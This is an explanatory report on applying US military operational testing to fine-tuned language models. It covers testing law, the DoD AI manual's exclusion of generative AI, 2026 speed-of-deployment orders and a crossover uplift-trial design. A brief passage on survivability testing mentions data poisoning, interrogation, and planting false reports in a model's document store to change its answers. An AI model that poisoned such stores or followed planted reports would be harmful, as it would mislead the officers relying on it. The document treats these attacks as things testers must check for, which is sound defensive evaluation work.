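# Adapting weapon-system operational testing to fine-tuned language models

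## What is operational testing, and what is a fine-tuned language model?

In operational testing, the kind of people who will use a military system try it on realistic missions against a realistic enemy, under testers who do not answer to the developer. In the United States, this happens late in a weapon's development, shortly before the armed forces commit to buying it in quantity. A fine-tuned language model is a general-purpose text-generating program that a developer has trained further on a narrower body of material, such as military doctrine or intelligence reporting. Military users want these models for staff and analytical work such as drafting assessments, searching message traffic and looking for flaws in a plan.

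### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing comes first. Engineers check a system against its technical specification while the design can still change. For example, they test whether the engine delivers the stated power or the radio reaches the stated range. Contractors and government staff both take part in developmental tests, but only the government conducts operational tests, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

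The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". This testing is needed because a rifle can meet every line of its specification and still be of little use to a tired squad in the mud. Testing with typical users matters as much as testing in realistic conditions, because a corporal with two weeks of training doesn't know, as the company's engineers do, which menu to avoid and which lever sticks.

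The Air Force has traditionally treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a system goes to the units if it passes its operational test and back to developmental testing if it fails. The law is less clear-cut because it sets no pass mark.

### One vehicle, from test plan to production decision

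The Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a tracked carrier that the Army bought to replace its old M113s, shows who does what in operational testing. Planning starts with the program manager, the official responsible for developing and buying the system. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that now governs this work, the program manager sets up a team of testers, users, intelligence analysts and various specialists, who write a master plan. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the plan to state what the testers will measure, how they will measure it, and which results must be available before each decision.

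The service's operational test agency, here the Army Test and Evaluation Command, writes the detailed plan for each trial. Its head reports to the Army's chief of staff, not to the program manager. For listed programs, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test directorate) must approve both documents before testing starts. The vehicle's trials took place before the instruction was issued, but the division of labour was much the same then.

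The directorate approved a plan in March 2018, and that September the Army held a limited user test, an early operational trial, at Fort Hood in Texas. DOT&E reported that a cavalry squadron from the 1st Cavalry Division used the vehicles while a mechanized infantry battalion played the enemy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)*, testers identified 24 items on the prototypes for the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to correct before the main trial.

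That main trial, the initial operational test, took place in July 2022. The directorate sent its report to Congress in January 2023 and judged the vehicle effective, suitable and survivable, according to DOT&E's *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)*. While the analysis was still under way, DOT&E had noted that the Army Acquisition Executive, the service's senior buying official, would decide on full-rate production, meaning manufacture in economic quantities once the design has settled.

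Some of the rules prevent the test from being scaled back unnoticed. The test agency and the directorate each analyse the data independently. Once a trial of a listed program has begun, the directorate must agree to any changes to the approved plan, and a test missing required data counts as unfinished unless the directorate waives the requirement. Contractor staff may take part only in the roles they would fill in real operations.

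Realism still depends on borrowing people and equipment from commanders who have other uses for them. The Army did not name its test unit for the February 2018 trial of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck, until November 2017. DOT&E warned that the late choice made it harder for the testers to write relevant missions and ensure the unit had the training and staff to carry them out. The plan also called for an amphibious ship, which the Navy had not committed.

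### The three verdicts

*Effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so it measures the unit's performance rather than the machine's. When soldiers tried an upgraded Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, at the Yakima Training Center in Washington state in 2018, the evidence for effectiveness was that the unit accomplished its task in 11 of 12 missions, according to Army Recognition's *Stryker family of vehicles FoV program in the FY2019 annual report*.

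*Suitability* is the degree to which the forces can put a system into the field and keep it working there. It includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, documentation and how well the system fits its users. The directorate found the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open truck, "not operationally suitable". Breaking Defense (2022) listed loss of steering, cracked seat frames and overheating engines among the problems. Most of the failures happened in the rugged desert at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The truck did better in the flatter woods of Fort Bragg, so testing it only there would have produced a more favorable report.

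*Survivability* is the degree to which a system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. The current definition covers cyberattacks and electronic jamming as well as physical attacks such as missiles, so survivability applies to software too. The directorate limited its survivability finding for the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle to "specified kinetic threats", with the details in a classified annex. If a system is a weapon, testers also assess its lethality.

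### Why Congress created the test directorate

The services had independent testing before the directorate existed. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to begin reporting operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told each service to give the work to a command independent of the developers and users, according to the National Academies. Congress added the directorate above the services in 1983, under a law that took effect on 1 November of that year, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

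Accounts of the reasons usually cite two weapons. The M16 rifle jammed in combat in Vietnam. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger testing, quotes a Marine who wrote that after some fights up to half the rifles had failed, and who knew of at least two men who died close to the enemy with jammed weapons. Part of the trouble came from a different gunpowder that the Army adopted after the early trials, so soldiers carried a slightly different combination of rifle and ammunition from the one testers had fired. The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, performed embarrassingly in its early trials. POGO counts it among the failures that led to the law, though the Secretary of Defense did not cancel the gun until 1985, when the directorate already existed.

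The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and cannot be responsible for developmental testing beyond giving advice. The office became responsible for survivability testing with live munitions in 1986, after an Air Force colonel, James Burton, had spent years pressing the Army to fire antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with its normal fuel and ammunition.

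Section 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the conditions for moving a major weapon program beyond low-rate production, the small first batch from which testers draw their vehicles or missiles. The program must first complete its initial operational test under a plan that the director has approved in writing as adequate. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or program documents does not count as that test. The director then gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary and the congressional defense committees must receive the same text of this opinion before the final decision to go beyond low-rate production.

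### A report and not a licence

Section 4171 does not require the opinion to be favourable. If the department puts a system into operational use before that final decision, the law requires the director to report as soon as practicable afterwards.

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the armoured truck whose trial lacked a ship, shows how this works. The services planned to buy about 58,000 of them. According to a GAO survey quoted by Defence Blog, testers found the trucks survivable and effective for small combat and transport missions but not suitable, because of low reliability, heavy maintenance, poor manuals and safety shortcomings, and DOT&E agreed. The Army's own testers recommended a conditional release to full-rate production for most variants. DOT&E sent its report to Congress in October 2018. Seapower (2019) reported that in February 2019, as the first trucks were about to reach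 a Marine infantry school in California, the Marine Corps program manager, Andrew Rodgers, told reporters that the findings came from year-old data and ignored the work done since. According to DOT&E's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)*, the Army Acquisition Executive approved full-rate production in May 2019, and a follow-on test took place in August.

Rodgers had a point that a test describes the vehicle as it was when tested. But only another test could show that the repairs had worked, and the production decision came first. POGO cites the F-35 fighter as a larger example, in which the program went ahead despite serious deficiencies that the directorate had reported. The directorate provides a record, available to the public or at least to Congress, that makes it harder for such decisions to go unnoticed. It has contributed less lately because the Secretary of Defense cut its staff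 by more than half in 2025 and, as POGO found, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports in July 2026.

The Pentagon uses "certify" for narrower approvals, such as airworthiness, nuclear safety or interoperability. Some of these work like licences; under the 2024 instruction, for example, a new capability or an upgrade must have its interoperability certification before fielding. An operational test does not result in such permission. For a language model, a certificate can sensibly mean an independent tester's statement that a named version met stated criteria within a stated operating envelope, which is the range of tasks and conditions for which test evidence exists. An official could still decide against fielding a certified model, or field one that has no certificate.

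### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

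Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and the operator sets T, the "temperature". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end.

Suppose the text so far is "The nearest intact bridge lies to the", and the only plausible next words are "north", "east" and "south", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the bridge is to the north, an officer who asks the same model the same question a hundred times will get a wrong direction about thirty-three times. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent, and the number of wrong answers falls to about thirteen. Each draw also affects what follows, because the model computes its next scores from text that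 includes the word just drawn. If that word is "east", the model may go on to describe the eastern route in confident detail.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the top-scoring token every time. This removes most of the variation, but not always all of it, because small rounding differences between runs on shared servers can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. It doesn't make the model more accurate. A model that wrongly gives "east" the highest score will now be wrong on every run instead of on some of them. Models can produce fluent falsehoods, or "hallucinations", because no step in the procedure compares the sentence with a map.

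### What changes between one version and the next

Training sets the weights. Software runs through a body of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A base model is trained this way on a vast, general collection of text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data.

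*Building a Specialized GPT*, an AFCEA article by Brandon Stackpole, a program manager in an Army signal command, describes how a language model might be fine-tuned for intelligence work. The developers first train the base model on unclassified military material so that it learns the vocabulary and the format of a brief. They then train it on classified libraries, using computers not connected to the internet. Finally, analysts with security clearances correct and rank its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

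Fine-tuning adjusts weights that general training has already set, and much of what the base model absorbed, including errors, stays in place. Stackpole's claim that the classified library becomes the model's "entire world" is therefore too strong. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken other abilities. For example, a model that improves at summarising naval reports may get worse at arithmetic.

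Retrieval changes a model's answers without changing the model's weights. A search program finds passages in a document store that relate to the user's question and copies them into the model's input. A clerk can therefore change the answers by adding a new field manual to the store or forgetting to remove an old one. The model still writes its answer token by token, and it can misread a passage, attach the wrong citation, or fill a gap with something from its training. These errors can occur even with the safeguard Stackpole describes, under which the model "isn't allowed to answer from memory" and must cite its sources. Citations help an analyst find such errors, but only if someone checks them.

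Instructions are text that the operator places before every request, such as an order to cite sources or to refuse certain subjects. They also leave the weights unchanged. An administrator can rewrite them in a minute, and a sentence added to fix one problem may change answers on unrelated tasks.

Replacing the base model is the most drastic change. The weights are all new, the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning, and instructions that suited the old model may work differently on the new one. Users may not notice, because the product can keep the same name and interface. The product name is therefore not enough to identify what is being tested. Testers test a version, which is one fixed combination of weights, instructions, retrieved documents and settings.

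A model can also, in principle, learn while in use by changing its weights, but the weights of most fielded language models stay frozen until the developer trains and issues a new set. A model may seem to learn during a conversation because the earlier exchanges remain part of its input, and a "memory" that lasts from one day to the next is usually a file of notes that the software feeds back in. User corrections may well improve the model, but only through the next round of training. The National Academies describe this cycle for military AI in general as monitoring the model in operation, collecting the cases it got wrong, retraining, and redeploying. They also expect that forward units with poor connections will need to retrain models in the field and send the updates back later. Two units could then hold different versions under one name, although each version would stay fixed until its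 next retraining.

Weapon testers make three assumptions. First, the system is fixed, so the vehicle they test is the same as the ones the factory will go on building. Second, failures are clear enough to count, so testers can divide the miles a truck drives by the number of times it breaks down. Third, the mission is known far enough in advance that planners can draw their scenarios from a list of the tasks the unit exists to perform.

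## Do military testing rules cover fine-tuned language models today?

The Pentagon has binding rules for the operational testing of AI, but they exclude generative AI, which includes language models. The general rules on testing weapons and software remain in force. A tester could use them to organise an operational test of a language model today, but would have no official procedure for the parts specific to the model.

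### Models already in use

American forces used language models inside the Maven Smart System during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven, a platform built by the software company Palantir, supports command and control and combines intelligence from many sources. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that military use of Maven has surged this year. Department leaders have also ordered its conversion into a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget.

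Maven belongs to the Super Intelligence Office, which supplies AI tools to the whole department. The office was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent notes that the order doesn't change the technology or the existing regulations. The administration also calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, so both names appear on official documents.

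The armed forces have their own versions of two commercial chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) described another project, GenAI.mil, as a way to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading American models at all classification levels.

A company can make a military version of a chatbot without fine-tuning the model, by installing its ordinary weights on a secure government network and changing the instructions. The strategy presents GenAI.mil as access to commercial models and doesn't mention further training on military material, which suggests that most of its users get general-purpose models. The department hasn't said in its announcements about Maven whether the models there are fine-tuned. Under a plan reported in 2026, however, companies would train versions of their models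 on classified data, which would produce fine-tuned models of the kind that Stackpole describes for intelligence work.

### The AI testing manual and its exclusion

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* sets the procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to programs on any acquisition route. It focuses on supervised learning, which it describes as the most mature area for such testing. In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on examples labelled with the right answer, such as aerial photographs marked "tank" or "no tank".

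Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other "advanced types of AI". The department will update the manual when test procedures for these techniques "mature". The paragraph sets no deadline and no standard for deciding when a procedure is mature.

A fine-tuned language model may fall outside the manual for two reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in the last stage of fine-tuning, after people have ranked the model's answers.

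Even so, the manual was clearly written with language models in mind. Its glossary defines "hallucination" as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and a paragraph on test plans lists hallucinations among the things that can push a system outside its expected bounds. An image classifier does not generate content, so these passages make the most sense for the systems that paragraph 1.1.b leaves out.

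The exclusion in paragraph 1.1.b applies only to the AI manual. Excluded models are still subject to operational testing under the general instruction and a separate manual on software, so if Maven becomes a program of record, testers can still call for a trial with typical users. The exclusion would make their work awkward, because the AI manual requires a test plan to consider every model in a system and the combined result. If one platform contains an image classifier and a language model that summarises the classifier's reports, the manual covers the classifier but not the language model, even though an analyst may see only the summary.

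The December 2024 text appears to be the current one, but it may soon be replaced. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The promise concerns testing in general and doesn't mention generative AI. DOT&E also calls for measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate," the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. A new manual might therefore cover language models but make independent testing less of a separate stage.

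### Which of the manual's demands would fit a language model

The manual is still the best available guide to what the Pentagon would want from a language model test. Its rules on data are the most detailed. They distinguish four datasets:

| Dataset | Use | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
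| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers assess operational performance | No |

The independent test set must not share any items with the other three. It must be operationally representative, draw on existing scenarios such as those the department uses for defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. It should include examples both like and unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions. The program manager and the test agency set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data, and the test agency holds back the independent set.

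Withholding test questions from the developer makes just as much sense for a language model, but it is much harder to prove that the developer has never seen them. The maker of an image classifier can hand over every training photograph for comparison. The manual assumes this kind of openness. Testers must have access to the training data, and contracts should help them obtain the trained weights. With a fine-tuned model, the government may well hold the military documents used for fine-tuning, but the base model was trained on a vast collection of general text that its maker may not disclose. That text could easily include an old staff-college exercise. Testers would therefore have to write new questions, and if the model runs on the company's servers, they would reveal those questions to the company the first time they used them.

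The manual's metrics carry over less well. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. The other two are:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose testers show a classifier 1,000 photographs, 50 of which contain a tank. It flags 60 photographs, and 45 of those contain a tank. Precision is 45/60, or 75 percent. Recall is 45/50, or 90 percent. Accuracy is 98 percent, because the classifier also correctly left 935 photographs unflagged. These figures depend on every photograph having one right label. A language model that sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine" can be scored the same way, but a two-page assessment of an enemy brigade has no single right label to compare it with.

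The manual warns testers that training the same model twice on the same data may give two different models. This applies to language models too, but they can also give different answers to the same question without any retraining. A test plan written for a classifier might run each item once, but for a language model at an ordinary sampling temperature, one run gives only a sample of the answers it might have written.

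The requirements for evaluating the human and the machine together need almost no changes for language models. Testers must look at the tasks the pair will perform, how usable the system is, how fast it responds, and whether the instructions given to users are good enough. They must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These checks matter at least as much for a program that writes fluent prose. The manual also calls for users to be able to interpret the system's decisions, and this requirement needs care. A language model will readily explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at that answer.

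The security requirements also fit well. Survivability tests must include data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model) and "interrogation" (questioning a system to extract information from it). Interrogation is arguably a bigger danger for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model is built to answer questions. Testers would need to extend the definition of poisoning to cover the document store, since an enemy who plants a false report there can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

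Test organisations must support returning a fielded system to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, when it misbehaves. For a language model this is technically simple if someone has kept the whole old version, including its instructions, retrieved documents and settings. Restoring the weights alone could produce an untested combination. If the model runs on a vendor's computers, the vendor must also agree to keep the old weights available.

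The manual also requires "timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the inputs a system receives in use. With a camera, software can compare this month's images with last month's and raise an alarm if they are darker or show more snow. Questions typed by staff officers are harder to compare. "Where is the nearest intact bridge?" is worded the same before and after an offensive, even though the right answer has changed. The requirement is reasonable for language models, but the usual statistical alarms would miss cases like this one.

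Finally, the program manager must write down criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding. The test plan must state when, how and how often developers retrain the model, and what regression testing follows. These duties could apply to a language model as written. But the manual sets no thresholds, so the criteria a program manager chooses determine when new testing is required. In Maven's case, the public doesn't know who would choose them. Pentagon spokespersons declined in November 2026 to confirm who directs the program, Vincent reported, and the Super Intelligence Office has removed all but its two top officials from its website.

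### Which documents bind and which advise

According to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, instructions and manuals set out what testers and program managers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The AI manual is therefore binding within its scope. For programs that the test directorate oversees, the directorate must approve any exception or deviation.

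The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is advice, not a rule. It comes from the office responsible for developmental testing, so it covers the engineers' stage of testing and not the trial with troops. The office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools that AI testing needs as "still emerging".

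The Super Intelligence Office published a framework for testing AI in 2024, under its old name. The manual makes that office responsible for issuing guidance, methods and best practices for AI testing, and the framework is part of this advisory work. Program managers may use any good ideas on language models they find in either document, but no rule requires them to.

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a binding directive that applies to AI in general rather than to one family of techniques. It covers a system from planning to disposal and makes named senior officers responsible for its safe and ethical use. A British language model project therefore has duties that its American counterpart lacks under DoD Manual 5000.101. But JSP 936 covers governance and assurance. It doesn't set out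 how to test a model with soldiers on a realistic mission, so British testers have little more guidance on that than American ones.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

While the testing rules wait for methods to mature, the department's leaders have ordered faster adoption. In the Department of War's AI strategy, a six-page memorandum signed on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders the Super Intelligence Office to arrange a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The schedule must make deployment within 30 days possible, but the department doesn't have to install every new model by then. Delivery speed is also to be "a primary procurement criterion" for models, so a company that needs longer will be at a disadvantage.

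Thirty days is very short by the standards of operational testing. The directorate's report on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle reached Congress about six months after the main trial. If a report on a language model took that long, the department might already have replaced the version it described.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and security approvals. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

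The board can waive many of the detailed testing rules because most of them are in departmental documents. It appears able to waive the withheld dataset, the evaluation of users with the machine, or the retest criteria. However, the manual reserves exceptions for listed programs to the test directorate, and the strategy doesn't specify who would prevail if the board and the directorate disagreed. The board may have little to waive for language models, since the AI manual doesn't apply to them.

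It cannot override acts of Congress. Section 4171 still requires an operational test before a major weapon program moves past low-rate production, though it is unclear what low-rate production would mean for software that an administrator can copy to another thousand users in an afternoon. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses the 30-day requirement alongside binding provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which also provides for an AI evaluation team and a sandbox.

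### The President's memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump issued a second set of orders, which cover the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and gave them 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could rapidly adopt new models from several companies.

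The memorandum gives testing more weight than the January strategy does. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies to apply "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation. It defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", much like a definition a weapon tester would use. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.

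Two of the memorandum's orders could help fill the gap that paragraph 1.1.b leaves. Under the first, officials were to draw up a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Under the second, the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until the end of October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not be able to read the methods. It also doesn't mention the test directorate. Methods from the NSA and the intelligence agencies may be strong on security and on checking that a model is the one the government approved, but the NSA's job is not to run trials with ordinary troops.

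Another clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated purpose is to protect troops from a supplier or enemy who might disable or alter their tools. It would also give testers the assurance they need that the version in use is still the one they tested. How much assurance it gives depends on what counts as material. A company might regard a small change to the instructions as routine maintenance, even though it creates a new version.

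### The case for speed

In his strategy, Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". He argues that the force that learns fastest will have the advantage, so the department should measure how quickly it adopts and updates AI, and it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". In his memorandum, Trump adds that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and left the forces dependent on single suppliers, while competitors kept deploying AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The government also argues that better AI protects American troops and allows more precise operations that harm fewer civilians.

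Hegseth also proposes an alternative to long testing before fielding. The department would put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback "within days not years", and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its users and makers intend.

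Part of this is right, and testers should take it seriously, because delay also harms people. A headquarters might ask a model 10,000 questions a month and get wrong answers to 8 percent of them, when a newer model would get 4 percent wrong. Keeping the old model for six months of testing would result in 2,400 more wrong answers. Such examples are plausible because frontier models have been improving quickly.

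However, the example assumes that somebody knows the two error rates on the headquarters' own questions, and finding them requires a test. A newer model can be better on average but worse at one task that matters, such as reading grid references. User feedback will catch the mistakes that users notice, but not a plausible wrong answer that an officer believes and passes on. The strategy orders the Super Intelligence Office to track deployment speed, usage, and effect on missions. Only the last of these could reveal that a popular model was misleading its users, and only if someone independently established the right answers. Hegseth's argument is strongest for low-stakes drafting, where errors do little harm and are easy to see, and weakest for intelligence assessments, where errors may be harmful and hard to notice.

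### What the test directorate has evaluated

DOT&E's latest annual report, for fiscal 2025, offers little sign that independent testers have kept up with the models in use. That year, DOT&E had 173 systems on its oversight list, approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports. The annual report has separate entries for trucks, missiles, ships, a payroll system and a health-records system, but none for Maven, GenAI.mil or any language model.

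This is partly because fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, before the January strategy and the Iran campaign. Still, the directorate completed a report that year for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems.

The directorate's own criteria also allow language models onto its oversight list. A program can qualify because it is expensive, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides or enables a critical warfighting capability. Maven could plausibly qualify on the second and third grounds. But the directorate may struggle to staff the extra oversight work. It names software integration and data analytics as skills that testers need to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and it plans to study which skills the recent cuts to the testing workforce have left in short supply.

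## What would a trial with representative users measure?

A trial with representative users would measure how well a military staff does the same work with and without the model. The system under test is the staff and the model together. Weapon testers likewise already define effectiveness by what a unit can do with its equipment.

### Why a model's score is not enough

Staff officers can correct a model's mistakes, overlook them or add their own. Suppose a model drafts an intelligence estimate containing 100 factual statements, of which 10 are wrong. The officers who check the draft find six of the errors, so four reach the commander. A newer model gets only six statements wrong, but because its drafts usually look right, the officers check less carefully and find just one error, so five reach the commander. The newer model would score higher on a test of factual accuracy without the officers,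 even though one more error reaches the commander when they use it.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Companies usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, likens benchmarks to developmental testing. O'Brien thinks they may sometimes help in an operational trial but aren't required for a good one.

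*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports a comparison by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which, as of 2024, Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly and the Corps's human analysts 84 percent. These figures are old and concern object recognition, not language. They don't measure how well an analyst would do with Maven's help. An analyst who always accepted Maven's answer would be right 60 percent of the time. If Maven and the analyst make errors independently, both are wrong on 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6 percent, of objects, so an analyst who always chose correctly when the two disagreed would be right about 94 percent of the time. The true figure depends on how analysts handle disagreements, which only a trial of analysts using Maven can measure.

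The comparison had the right kind of participants, but it falls short of an operational test because the analysts competed against the machine instead of using it, and the corps was evaluating a system it had helped to create. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies during its Scarlet Dragon exercises. The human baseline is still valuable, and Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to measure accuracy against analysts in the same way, using classified operational data. They also want separate experiments on how closely operators check the machine at wartime speed.

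CSIS, another think tank, proposes a more direct approach in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. In an "uplift study", people perform the same task with and without AI assistance, and the difference shows how much the AI improves mission performance, in units such as decision time saved or errors avoided. CSIS compares this to a randomised trial in medicine. It also recommends testing models as the forces would test junior staff officers, on whether they can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. This recommendation is a good guide to choosing tasks, but a model that passed such a test on its own would still need the uplift study.

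### Designing a trial with brigade staffs

CSIS doesn't specify who should take part in an uplift study or in what order they should work. Suppose the Army wants to give its brigade planning staffs a model fine-tuned on doctrine and past orders. The model would search reports, draft intelligence estimates and look for flaws in plans. The Army's testers want to know whether staffs plan better with the model.

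Testers begin by choosing one version of the model to use for the whole trial. They clear the conversation history between sessions, because one staff's questions would otherwise remain in the model's input and could affect the answers the next staff receives.

Twelve brigades each send a planning staff of eight, with the usual mix of experience, to take part in the trial. The Army orders the staffs to attend instead of asking for volunteers, and gives them only the training it plans to give every brigade.

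When a staff works without the model, it keeps everything else it uses today, including any general-purpose chatbot already on its network. Taking that chatbot away would make the fine-tuned model look more useful than it is. To learn how a staff performs with no AI, the Army would also need a third set of sessions.

Next, the testers write two matched scenarios. In scenario A the brigade must cross a river, and in scenario B it must defend a town. Both contain the same number of reports, enemy units and contradictions between sources. Retired planners try them out, and the testers adjust them until they are about equally hard. Each staff has five hours to prepare a plan and brief it to a retired officer playing the brigade commander. An opposing team plays the enemy, cuts the network for part of the session and slips false reports into the message traffic. It does the same to every staff,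 with or without the model.

### Why the order matters

Each staff works one scenario with the model and the other without it. Because every staff serves as its own comparison, a very good or very bad staff doesn't distort the result. But people also improve with practice, and matched scenarios never match perfectly. A crossover design deals with both problems by varying the order. Statistically, the testers assume that the number of errors in a plan is a sum:

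errors = staff's usual level + scenario effect + day effect + model effect + chance

Suppose an average staff makes 10 errors on scenario A on the first day without the model. Scenario B adds one error because it is slightly harder, practice removes three on the second day, and the model removes two. Leaving chance aside, the results would be:

| Staffs | Day 1 | Day 2 | Errors with the model minus errors without it |
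|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A without model: 10 | B with model: 6 | −4 |
| 4–6 | A with model: 8 | B without model: 8 | 0 |
| 7–9 | B without model: 11 | A with model: 5 | −6 |
| 10–12 | B with model: 9 | A without model: 7 | +2 |

The last column averages −2, the model's true effect, because the practice and scenario effects cancel out. If all twelve staffs had followed the order in the top row, the testers would have concluded that the model removed four errors instead of two.

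The design is vulnerable to carryover. A staff that uses the model on the first day may copy the layout of the model's estimates on the second day and so work better without it than it otherwise would. This would make the model look less useful. The testers can reduce the problem by leaving a few days between sessions and letting every staff practise with the model beforehand. They can also look at the first day alone, before any carryover between sessions can occur. In the example, staffs without the model average 10.5 errors that day and staffs with it average 8.5, which again gives a difference of two. If the first day and the full trial gave very different results, the testers should suspect carryover. However, the first-day comparison is between different staffs, so one weak staff can distort it more easily.

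### Factors, levels and random draws

A factor is anything that may change the result, and its levels are the values it takes in the trial. Time available is a factor, and its levels could be two hours and five hours. O'Brien describes conditions as levels put in terms a commander would recognise, such as "Arctic in winter" instead of minus 40 degrees. Testers vary the factors they most want to learn about, hold others constant, and record the ones they can't control. In the brigade trial they vary the model, the scenario and the day, hold the time available at five hours, and record each officer's experience.

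The testers assign staffs to the rows of the table by random draw. If brigade commanders chose, the most enthusiastic might all ask to use the model first. Randomisation also protects against differences nobody has thought of, though with only twelve staffs the draw can still produce uneven groups. If four staffs have just returned from a major exercise, the testers can use a separate draw to put one in each row.

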